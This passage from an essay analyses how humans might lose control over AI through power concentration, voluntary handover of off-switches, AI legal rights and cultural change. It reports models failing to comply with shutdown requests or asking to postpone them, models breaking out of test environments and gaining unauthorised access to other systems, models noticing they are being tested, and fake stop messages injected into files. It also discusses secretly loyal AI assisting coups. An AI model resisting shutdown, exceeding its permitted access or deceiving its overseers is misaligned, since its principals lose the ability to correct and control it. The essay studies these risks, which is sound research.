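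A story that ends with a new AI system seizing power is still about aligned AI, and belongs with gradual disempowerment, only if the earlier, obedient period removed something that would have stopped the takeover. If the new system could have seized power whether or not people had handed their institutions to AI, the story is an ordinary takeover argument. For example, obedient AI might run ministries so well for twenty years that no staff remain who could do without it, so people couldn't switch everything off when a bad system appeared. Uuk and colleagues use a distinction from the International AI Safety Report between passive loss of control, in which people delegate decisions they can no longer oversee, and active loss of control, in which AI resists human control. This pathway needs the passive kind first and then the active kind. Even then, the critic who replied to Kulveit might prefer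 to call it competitive pressure to hand over to misaligned AI, which would be a fair description.

### How far current models fall short

Current models usually stop when told, but not always. In *ShutdownMod*, another study that Thornley co-wrote, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into records of software work and gave the records to seven recent models. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% in sessions from real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, did worst, failing 11.7% of the time on the command-line tasks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol failed less than 0.5% of the time in all three settings, but no model complied every time.

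Unclear authority explains only some of these failures. In the developers' sessions, 61% of them came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a shutdown request and then asked to postpone it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. However, asking for time to submit code is very different from resisting shutdown during a catastrophe.

Without the signature check, Fable 5's failures on the command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%. But obeying every request to stop is also a fault. When the researchers hid fake stop messages in files the models were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases and Fable 5 in only one. A system that can be shut down has to obey its principals without letting a stranger switch it off, so it needs a reliable way to tell them apart.

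The companies' own reports describe wider failures of control. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this incident and the growing abilities of its next model had made stronger monitoring, alignment and containment more urgent. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, three of them through a search of about 141,000 test records. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after such incidents. None of these reports describes a model refusing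 an order to shut down, but they do show models going beyond what their principals had allowed, which contradicts the assumption that the AI is aligned.

Good test results may also overstate how well models behave, because models sometimes suspect they are being tested. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the records from its main set of behavioural tests, and especially often in scenarios about resisting shutdown. Biyani and colleagues found that tests built from real developers' conversations were much harder to recognise as tests than those built from standard benchmarks.

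## Pathways through the people who hold the switch

Even if the remaining failures disappeared and every AI system in a country stopped when its principals told it to, someone would still have to give the order. At the benefits agency, that is the minister, who answers to voters. In a fully automated company it might be a board of twelve, and in a dictatorship, one man. People could lose control because the group that can give the order keeps shrinking, or because its members decide to give up the switch. GideonF's post lists these two pathways as power concentration and handover.

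### How control narrows to a few people

In March 1920 the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp seized Berlin with the help of rebel troops and declared himself chancellor of Germany. Workers went on a general strike, senior civil servants refused to carry out his orders, and he gave up after four days.

A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would still need the same people today, but AI could replace them one group at a time. Clerks would probably be first, because AI is already good at office work. If a ministry's AI obeys whoever holds the office, an order to freeze opponents' bank accounts no longer passes through hundreds of officials who might stall, leak or resign. Police informers could be next. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI dramatically cuts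 the cost and labour of surveillance on that scale. Strikes would also be less effective, because a fully automated power station would keep running during a walkout.

Machines would probably replace soldiers and manual workers last. Anthropic estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but that they are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of them. A dictator might care less about the cost than an employer would.

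Taxpayers have a hold over the state as well, and Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood that shows how it could weaken. The most a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of the whole economy, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital and ε measures how readily taxable earnings shrink when taxes rise. If workers receive 60% of income and ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of the economy. If their share falls to 10%, the maximum is below 10%, and at 1% it is about 1%. By then a tax strike would hardly trouble the government.

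Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine use the term "intelligence curse" for the loss of incentive to invest in people when governments and companies get their income from AI. Drago and Laine apply this even to jobs that most people would rather leave to humans. Parents may want a human teacher, but if their children will never earn taxable wages, the government has no financial reason to pay for the school.

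A critic of *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people might live on investments instead of wages, with AI advisers managing the money, and that property already depends entirely on the state to protect it. Defenders of the paper answer that someone who loses their savings today can still work, whereas someone with no other income might starve. They also pointed out in 2025 that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies. The critic accepted that such limits favour the few people who can invest, which concedes the point about power concentration, though not about everyone losing control.

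A would-be dictator doesn't have to wait for this process to finish. In their 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how leaders could replace their staff with AI that is openly loyal to them personally. Someone who helps build an AI could also make it secretly loyal to a plotter, so that a system the whole army relies on would help the plotter during a coup. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan and hack better than anyone who might stop them.

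Secret loyalty is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the AI is aligned. An army's AI that secretly obeyed a plotter would be deceiving the generals who officially hold its off-switch, and it might not stop for them. Open loyalty to a president is consistent with the assumption, because the AI does what its principal wants and would stop if he told it to. An argument about obedient AI is therefore stronger if it assumes open loyalty, but whoever makes it must explain why courts, legislators and officers would let the president install such a system in plain view. Auditors who search for hidden goals would not help, because the AI's loyalty would already be public.

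### What happened in countries that live on oil

No government has yet got most of its income from AI, so the closest evidence comes from oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences such as income. Other mineral exports had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not.

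Comparisons between countries can mislead, though. A country may depend on oil because its rulers have scared away other businesses, in which case the bad government came first. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) therefore followed countries over time, using data from as far back as 1800, to see whether each became more authoritarian as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such pattern, and many of their tests suggested the opposite. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) argued that this analysis had averaged together two different periods. In their results, oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries took over revenue that foreign companies had been keeping.

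If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who collects the money. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational AI companies can move their profits to low-tax countries. In many places, then, the companies' owners would have an independent income, while the government might be short of money and still rely on its citizens.

How democratic a country was before it found oil also matters. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Norway, the usual example, has put more than $1.7 trillion of its oil money into a public fund, over $300,000 for each citizen.

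Results vary widely even among dictatorships. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each spent decades under a single autocrat. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. (Irwin and colleagues write that most people in oil states such as Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to believe given these figures.) Eibl and Hertog argue that some rulers bought the public off with welfare because they faced credible threats of revolt. A government that used AI for cheap surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear from a revolt, and so less reason to provide welfare.

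The oil studies suggest only that income that doesn't come from citizens makes it harder for them to win democracy, at least where the state collects that income, and does less harm to democracies that already work. Full automation could do more harm, because it could replace the soldiers and clerks that every oil state still needs. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a similar dependence on AI companies as a sign that the curse had begun.

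### Why a dictatorship isn't the end of the pathway

A dictator with an obedient army of machines could still change civilisation's direction, and he or his successor might give some power back. Sienicki and Sienicki also say that concentration of power alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment.

For everyone to lose control, the dictator would have to give up the switch, die without leaving it to anybody, or lose to rivals who never stop their AI. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* suggested that someone short-sighted might be tempted by a bargain in which he would be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which the AI would take over his domain and do as it pleased. The critic replied that the dictator could instead hand over to an AI that represented his interests. That would be a better deal for him, but people would still lose control if nobody alive could correct the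 AI afterwards.

A coup might also end in an AI takeover that nobody chose. One reader of the coup report argued that a plotter has to trust the AI to seize power for him and can't easily have people monitor it at the same time. If the AI turned out to be less aligned than he thought, he would have made it easier for the AI to take power itself. This risk is serious, but it depends on dropping the assumption that the AI is aligned.

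Power concentration makes a voluntary handover more likely because fewer people have to agree to it. Suppose, for illustration, that each ruler has a 5% chance of giving up the switch for good. The chance that at least one of twenty successive rulers does so is about 64% (1 − 0.95^20), and one is enough if nobody can reverse the decision. If ten people each held a switch that could stop everything, all ten would have to give theirs up. If each had the same 5% chance and decided independently, the probability would be about one in ten trillion. Real people read the same books and listen to similar advisers, so the true figure would be far higher, but still well below 5% unless they nearly always agreed. A ruler can hand over only the country he rules, which leaves the others under human control. For humans to lose control everywhere, there would have to be a world government, many rulers who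 make the same choice, or a reason why the first automated state would beat the rest.

### What giving up the switch involves

A ruler who promises never to use the switch can later break that promise. To make the handover permanent, he would have to destroy every means of shutting the system down or order the AI to ignore all later orders to stop. An AI that merely does what it is told might obey that order, but one that is corrigible in Soares's sense might refuse, because it would try to preserve people's ability to correct it. Engineers could also build a new switch if they still had access to the hardware and somebody had the authority to send them in. A convincing argument that the handover would be permanent therefore has to explain what happens to the existing means of shutdown, how the AI responds to the order, and why engineers could not build a new switch.

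The motives in GideonF's post also need to be strong enough to explain a permanent choice. Many people would let an AI run a ministry for a year because they admired it, but far fewer would make sure that they could never get the ministry back.

The motive may come from the organisation rather than the person. GideonF suggests that principals can absorb the logic of the organisations they serve until they become something like tools of that logic. A director might privately want to keep the switch but vote to remove it because customers demand a guarantee that the service will never stop. If the company's AI is aligned to the company, its advice could add to the pressure on him to remove the switch.

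### Belief that the AI matters morally

A principal who believes that an AI can suffer or has interests of its own may think it wrong to hold the power to end it. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which measures how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, cites a representative survey in which one in five American adults thought that some AI systems were already sentient and 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. A principal could also have moral concerns without being sure that an AI is sentient. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long think that people have a duty to extend moral consideration to AI by 2030 because there is a non-negligible chance that it is conscious. John Danaher thinks that a robot that consistently behaves like a being with moral status should be given a comparable status.

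None of this shows how many people would give up an off-switch. Someone can support rights for sentient AI while doubting that any will ever exist, and a right to decent treatment does not include a right to keep running. Nearly everyone believes dogs are sentient, yet owners still decide when to have their dogs put down.

The behaviour of AI companies is better evidence, because they hold switches. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models when it retires them and to record any preferences they express. It gave four reasons. The first was safety, since some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. The last and "most speculative"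 was the welfare of the models. Anthropic did not promise to act on the models' preferences, but after a trial interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6 it adopted a standard procedure and published guidance for users, as the model had requested.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model stayed available to paying users, and the company gave it a newsletter because it had asked for somewhere to publish its reflections. Anthropic's staff read each essay before posting it and can veto it, though they expect to do so rarely. The company says it is uncertain whether its models have moral status.

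Anthropic has given up very little control by making these concessions. It still decides when to retire its models, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises only that the current Claude Fable 5.2 won't be retired before 9 November 2027. Keeping the weights may even weaken the moral objection to shutdown, since a system that someone can start again hasn't obviously died. A principal with the same worries could therefore switch an AI off with a fairly clear conscience if he stored a copy. The objection would be harder to answer if he thought it was wrong to stop the AI against its wishes, even briefly.

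### Attachment

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users. Thousands protested within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back as an option. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. One user, who had named the model Rui, wrote of its replacement, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks.

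The protest continued after the initial shock. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 28% said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. Of the posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% called for access to the model, and 12% appealed to rights or welfare, including the rights of both users and AI. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-4o, and has so far published only preliminary checks on part of the results.

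A chatbot can produce this effect without wanting to survive. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment itself a safety concern. Developers who train a model to be pleasant company may unintentionally make it harder to switch off.

But OpenAI did retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when, according to OpenAI (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were revolting again, and Wu found more posts around that date than at any other time in the eight months, but this time the company didn't give way. It had spent the months in between making newer models warmer and easier to customise, so most of the people who might have objected had already moved to them.

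The protesters never controlled the switch, and the people who did felt differently. Wu quotes one member of OpenAI's technical staff, who posts as roon, as hoping that the model "dies soon". The episode shows that attached users can delay a shutdown, in this case by about six months, but we can learn very little from it about what would happen if the attached person were a president. Nobody seems to have studied attachment to AI among people with that kind of authority, but it isn't hard to imagine in a dictator who distrusts everyone around him and has confided in the same AI adviser every day for thirty years.

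### The AI as a worthy successor

Some people believe that AI should eventually replace humanity, or at least govern it, because it would do better. Chin and colleagues report that this view, known as AI successionism, has been gaining momentum. They count Daniel Faggella among its more moderate supporters. He opposes human torment and destruction but is open to a future that belongs to digital species. Their more extreme example is Way of the Future, an attempt in 2015 to found a religion that would worship a god based on AI. They concede that some of these movements may not have lasted long.

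These examples show that some people hold this belief, but nobody has shown how common it is or whether its supporters are likely to gain important positions. It would help to know what the directors and senior engineers of AI companies think, and whether they would act on their views when their own authority was at stake. A survey of the public wouldn't be enough, because one believer in a powerful position could matter more than a great many without power.

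Successionism also raises the question of whether a handover would be bad. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours accepts in its profile *Gradual disempowerment* that people might one day be happy to leave the future to AI systems they saw as worthy descendants, and that some versions of this could look like a utopia. It worries that the successors might have no conscious experiences, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy what they built. A principal could easily mistake such an AI for a conscious one if it talked movingly about its feelings. He would also be deciding for everyone else. Some people would call a handover a success if humanity chose it after long debate, but few would if one chairman chose it out of private conviction.

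### Values fixed for good

A ruler may care more about what his successors believe than about who they are. GideonF suggests that a ruler with a religious or political creed might hand power to an AI that will never abandon that creed, to protect it from everyone, including his own future self.

Dictators have a practical reason to want an aligned AI as their successor. An heir with enough support to take over smoothly also has enough support to take over early, which is why many autocrats avoid naming one. An aligned AI that doesn't seek power for itself could wait indefinitely. After the ruler died, it would keep doing what he wanted, and no living person would have the right to tell it otherwise. Humanity would then have no influence over its own future, even though the AI was still perfectly aligned to the ruler.

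Rulers and founders have often tried to bind their successors through dynasties, endowments and official creeds, which later generations have usually reinterpreted or ignored. An AI could prevent that more reliably than any priesthood, but it would have to apply the founder's wishes to situations he never imagined, and he would need great confidence in how it would do so. He would also have every reason to keep his veto while he lived. The wish to bind successors therefore explains a handover to AI at his death better than an earlier one, and waiting until then gives other people time to see the handover coming.

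### Fear that someone will misuse the switch

A principal who values human control might still decide that a particular switch is too dangerous to keep. A rival might capture it, a hacker might trigger it, or a flatterer might talk the principal into using it at the wrong moment. Some of these fears are reasonable, since Biyani and colleagues halted a leading model with fake stop messages.

Directors also worry that other directors will misuse the switch. Suppose any of a company's twelve directors can stop its AI, and each has a 2% chance every year of doing so for a bad reason. If they act independently, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year is about 22%. Directors who expected that might well vote to remove the switch. They could instead require two directors to act together. This would keep people in control, and the chance that two or more directors would misuse their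 power in the same year is only about 2%.

Similar measures exist for most of the other fears. Most hackers can't reach a switch with no network connection, and GideonF isn't sure the argument about cyberattacks makes sense. A principal who doubts his own judgement can impose a waiting period on himself. In the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. Their engineers considered a fully automatic system for launching the missiles, but the system they built, Perimeter, left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

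Fear would lead the directors to hand over control completely only if such measures seemed useless, for instance because attacks came too fast for two people to confer, or because the directors trusted the AI more than they trusted one another.

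## Pathways through law and culture

A minister who wants to keep the off switch could still lose the legal right to use it. Suppose that parliament, in the invented country with the automated benefits agency, forbids anyone to shut down an advanced AI system arbitrarily. The engineers who test the switch every spring would then need a court order. The switch would still stop the AI, but pressing it without permission would be illegal. Culture could have a similar effect without any new law, if the minister and her voters came to believe that nobody should press the switch.

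### How a right could remove the switch

The legal pathway begins when a legislature gives AI systems a right not to be switched off. Developers comply with the law, or AI systems that obey the law comply on their own. Developers then stop building off switches into new systems, because a switch that nobody may use costs money and gives hackers a target. By the time people want to repeal the law, few of the systems in use have an off switch.

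This could happen within one term of government. If operators replace a third of their systems every year and no replacement has a switch, 56% of systems will lack one after two years, 80% after four and 91% after six. A government that repealed the law after four years could lawfully use the remaining switches, but only a fifth of the systems would have them. It could also order developers to fit switches again, and at the same pace of replacement most systems would have one within two years. The loss would be permanent only if something stopped people from repealing the law or replacing the systems.

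If AI systems had the right to vote, they might be able to block constitutional changes. In a country with 50 million human voters, slightly more than 25 million AI voters would make up over a third of the electorate. If they voted together and seats matched votes, they could block any change that needed a two-thirds majority. Operators can copy AI systems, so they might create 25 million new voters in an afternoon. But an aligned AI would presumably vote as its principal wished, so whoever ran the most copies would control the most new votes. That would be power concentration, and people in general would lose control only if the AI systems voted independently of their principals. Giving AI systems the right to hold office could go further and leave an institution with no human who had even nominal authority to stop it.

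Property rights could let AI systems build up wealth, and with it economic and political influence. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson gives two reasons why AI systems might not get rich. Because they are easy to copy, competition could push their wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax AI wages at more than 50%. Someone in the discussion replied that companies face competition too, yet some earn more than they spend and use the surplus to gain a lasting advantage.

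### AI that obeys the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that developers design AI agents to obey human laws, partly to stop a would-be dictator from using them as an obedient staff. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before governments give AI agents official power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when ordered not to. Such an agent would refuse a president's unlawful order to freeze his opponents' bank accounts.

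The proposal would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons, and it doesn't require giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares this with Spanish law, which already recognises entities without legal personality. For example, an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted can owe tax.

Law-following AI protects people only as well as the law does. After the United States Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act in 1850, some juries in the North refused to convict people who had helped slaves escape. An AI that enforced every valid law would have convicted those defendants. A ruler who controls the legislature could therefore change the law first and then rely on AI to enforce it, without human officials who might have refused to enforce it.

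A legal right against shutdown would bring the AI's obedience to the law into conflict with its obedience to its principal. If the principal unlawfully ordered it to stop, an AI that put the law first would keep running, so it could no longer be reliably switched off. Developers could avoid this by training the AI to stop even when the order is unlawful, and leave it to the courts to punish whoever gave the order. However, a parliament that took the right seriously might forbid that training. But an AI that stays on because the law protects it should accept shutdown again as soon as parliament repeals the protection. So if the AI follows the law, this pathway leads to a loss of control only if parliament can't repeal that protection.

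### Clauses that nobody can amend

Some constitutions contain provisions that even a unanimous parliament can't amend. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would affect the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which protect human dignity and democracy, or abolish the federal system. The drafters wrote the clause in 1949, sixteen years after Hitler used an act of parliament to dismantle democracy. If a constitution protected the continued existence of AI systems in the same way, no later majority could lawfully remove the protection by amendment.

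People have found ways around these clauses. Under Article 146, the Basic Law will lapse if the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Honduras had an unamendable ban on re-electing presidents until judges on its Supreme Court set it aside in 2015, and the president won a second term two years later. Law-following AI might make getting around such clauses harder. If AI ran the courts and refused to reinterpret such a clause, people would have to overthrow the government, and they might fail if the police and army were also machines.

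Unamendable clauses can also protect human control. Under Article 20 of Germany's Basic Law, all state authority comes from the people, so a law that transferred this authority to AI would probably be invalid. California may get a weaker protection. According to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026), state assembly member Maggy Krell planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking. Legislators in several states and in Congress have already disclosed that they use AI to draft bills.

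### The case for giving AI rights

A legislature might have good reasons to start granting AI rights. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that such rights could protect people. They expect human-level AI to pursue goals that people don't want by default, which would put the two sides in strategic competition. Each side would then do better by disabling the other first, although both would prefer peace.

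In an invented example, each side scores 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the two sides can trade, and trade adds 2 to each side's score when both keep the peace, then mutual peace is worth 5 to each and neither gains by attacking a peaceful partner. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

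Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which make trade possible. Companies already have all three. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one many animals have, would have little effect, and in the example it would leave the scores unchanged.

The argument gives little reason to grant rights to AI that accepts shutdown and doesn't seek power, because people are not in conflict with it. The argument matters more if people can't tell whether an AI is aligned. These rights don't include protection from shutdown, but people could easily extend the argument to cover it, since an AI gains little from a promise of many years of trade if its partner may delete it tomorrow.

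There is also a moral case for AI rights, which doesn't depend on a conflict. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. If AI did, a legal system that treated it as a tool could permit cruelty on an enormous scale. A right could address this worry and still let people switch AI off. The law could let people stop a system at once, require them to keep a copy, and have a court decide afterwards whether they had good reason, much as it lets police arrest suspects before a trial.

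Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose even limited rights for AI. They think that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they had would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because AI systems run as swarms and not as single lasting individuals. They also argue that almost any right would start a slide towards human disempowerment. The history of companies partly supports the second argument, since it suggests that one right can lead to another but doesn't have to. American companies won the right to spend unlimited money on independent political advertising in 2010, long after they had gained the right to own property. But even after centuries of owning property, companies almost never vote in public elections. The City of London, where businesses appoint some of the voters in local elections, is a rare exception.

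### What legislatures are doing

Most American states that have acted on AI rights have moved to deny them. By June 2026, The Regulatory Review had counted at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, moral status or legal personhood. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In March 2026, Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved a similar bill by 94 votes to 2. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Cody Maynard, an Oklahoma legislator who thinks AI should have no "more rights than a hammer would".

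Tennessee seems to have become the fourth state with such a law. AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) lists Tennessee's bill among those the governor signed in April, although The Regulatory Review still described it as pending in June. Hoel and Aguirre's count of at least four states is consistent with the April signing. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reported in September that Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to rule out AI personhood and to stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability. An Ohio bill would also forbid people to marry an AI system or appoint one to a company's management, according to LexisNexis' *AI Industry Looking to Spend Big on State Races Next Year* (2025).

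These laws would slow the legal pathway without blocking it, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by a simple majority. The Regulatory Review complains, however, that they close the question permanently, because none of them expires or requires anyone to review the science. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for the legal rights of animals, is already challenging Utah's law in court.

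Delaware has come closest to moving the other way. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* reports that Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, and John Nay, who runs Norm Ai, have proposed a new kind of firm called an artificial intelligence company. An AI agent would manage the firm, which could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. In their commentary for Fortune (2026), they argue that a legal identity would make AI easier to hold to account, because people harmed by an agent would have a definite target for their claims.

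The details give people a great deal of control, which is almost the opposite of a right against arbitrary shutdown. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft from June, would require every such firm to have exactly one owner, who could change the agent's training and abilities. Applicants would have to swear that they could terminate the agent. A state official with reasonable grounds to think the firm was harming the public could order it to dissolve, and the owner could appeal only to the committee that runs the programme.

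Two provisions could still make shutdown harder. The owner would owe the firm duties of loyalty and care, which might give a court some reason to question a decision to cripple it. An applicant whose test created continuing obligations to customers would have to fulfil them after the test ended, or find someone else who would. These are normal features of company law, and their effects are mild while the firms are few and small, but they would matter more if thousands of essential services ran this way.

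Delaware's plan to let AI run companies as a test may not become law. In November it was still a draft that nobody had introduced in the state's legislature (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026). James Comer, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan on 26 October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would class AI systems as products, so that people could sue their developers over defects.

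The first link in the legal pathway is the weakest today, because none of these measures would give an AI a right to keep running, and the most permissive of them requires an off-switch.

### How AI could change what people want

A vote of 94 to 2 reflects a culture in which most people think of AI as a tool. In the cultural pathway, AI comes to produce most of what people read and watch, and AI systems learn from one another's work. Views that favour giving up human control, such as the view that AI would be a worthy successor to humanity, spread among these systems. Voters and principals eventually come to share these views, and then they change the law or give up the ability to switch the AI off.

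In *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo (2026) considers culture the most dangerous route to disempowerment because its effects are hard to see. People notice when they lose their jobs or their votes stop mattering, but if culture changes what they want, they experience the change as their own opinion. Sahoo says AI could displace people by making the stories, images and analysis, by choosing which of them people see, and by replacing the friends, teachers and opponents with whom people work out what they think.

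The first of these has gone much further in production than in consumption. The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from a public web archive, published between January 2020 and May 2025. By November 2024, AI was writing about half of the new articles, but people had written 86% of those that ranked in Google searches. The gap is wider in music. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer reported that about 50,000 of the tracks it received each day, or 34%, were entirely AI-generated, but that they attracted only about 0.5% of listening. Detectors make mistakes, and AI's share may well be higher now because both sets of figures are at least a year old.

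Sahoo proposes an index that would weight culture by the attention it gets. It adds up four scores,

index = *w*₁*P* + *w*₂*S* + *w*₃*I* + *w*₄*D*,

where *P* is the human share of what people consume, *S* the share of choices about distribution that people make, *I* the extent to which people interact with one another and not with AI, and *D* the diversity of AI-made culture. The weights add up to 1. No country has calculated the index, and a single number could hide the most important change. With equal weights, a country that scored 0.9 on everything except *S* would get 0.7 overall even if machines made nine-tenths of the choices about what people saw.

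### How ideas pass between AI systems

AI systems can pick up preferences from each other without people noticing. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any list that didn't follow a strict format, and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. When they asked the second copy for its favourite animal, it chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built on different base models. A developer that trains each model on the output of an earlier, related one could therefore pass on a preference that no one reading the data would find.

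Groups of AI agents can also develop customs that nobody gave them. Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) put language models into groups of 24 to 200 and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair picked a name from a list, and both scored points if their names matched. Agents could remember only their own recent rounds. The groups settled on a single name, and some names won more often than they would by chance, even where agents tested alone had shown no preference. A minority of agents that always picked a different name could then convert the whole group to it.

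These experiments show that AI systems can transmit and amplify small biases, but picking a name or liking owls is very different from believing that people should give up control. The experiments also don't show that the biases would favour AI, though selection could have that effect. Systems that stay in service longer have more time to publish, so a style of writing that makes users defend a model against retirement could become more common.

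An AI writing assistant can influence its users' opinions as well as what they write. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. They were about twice as likely as those without an assistant to argue for that side, and more likely to agree with it in a survey afterwards. The experiment covered a single writing session on a topic few people feel strongly about, and nobody has shown that a similar assistant could persuade a minister to give up her veto.

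### Whether buyers control culture

Davidson objects that people would still decide what gets made. If they have much more money than AI systems, their spending determines which culture is profitable, even if AI produces all of it. Davidson expects that some people will fall for harmful content, but that they will visibly do badly and lose status. Others will choose culture that helps them flourish, and the next generation will copy those who do well.

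Kulveit's reply builds on a point he and his colleagues made in their paper, that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them. He says culture is to some extent "what the consumers are made of", whereas economists usually take what buyers want as given. Whoever dominates the production of culture therefore also influences the demand for it. His example is political discussion on Twitter, where anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan influence American users. He thinks these accounts affect the views of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people who run them.

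Davidson answers that people will own the AI systems that make the culture, so they can still control the culture that shapes them. He also doubts that an idea would spread if it made someone like Musk much less effective. One of the paper's defenders replies that people already own the businesses that produce clickbait, and those businesses produce it because it is profitable. A shareholder in such a company might dislike everything it publishes.

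Davidson's argument works best for harms that show up in individual lives. If a habit leaves people lonely or poor, others have a reason to avoid it. The belief that AI should take over doesn't harm believers in this way, and they may even get rich by automating faster than more cautious rivals. Davidson describes this possibility himself when he tries to build the best case for gradual disempowerment, in which people who profit from giving AI more control adopt beliefs that justify it, while those who disapprove start fewer AI companies and lose influence. He still finds a change on that scale unlikely, partly because culture often changes as older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer. Someone replied in the discussion that old people usually lose their influence well before they die.

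### What happened to Europe's kings

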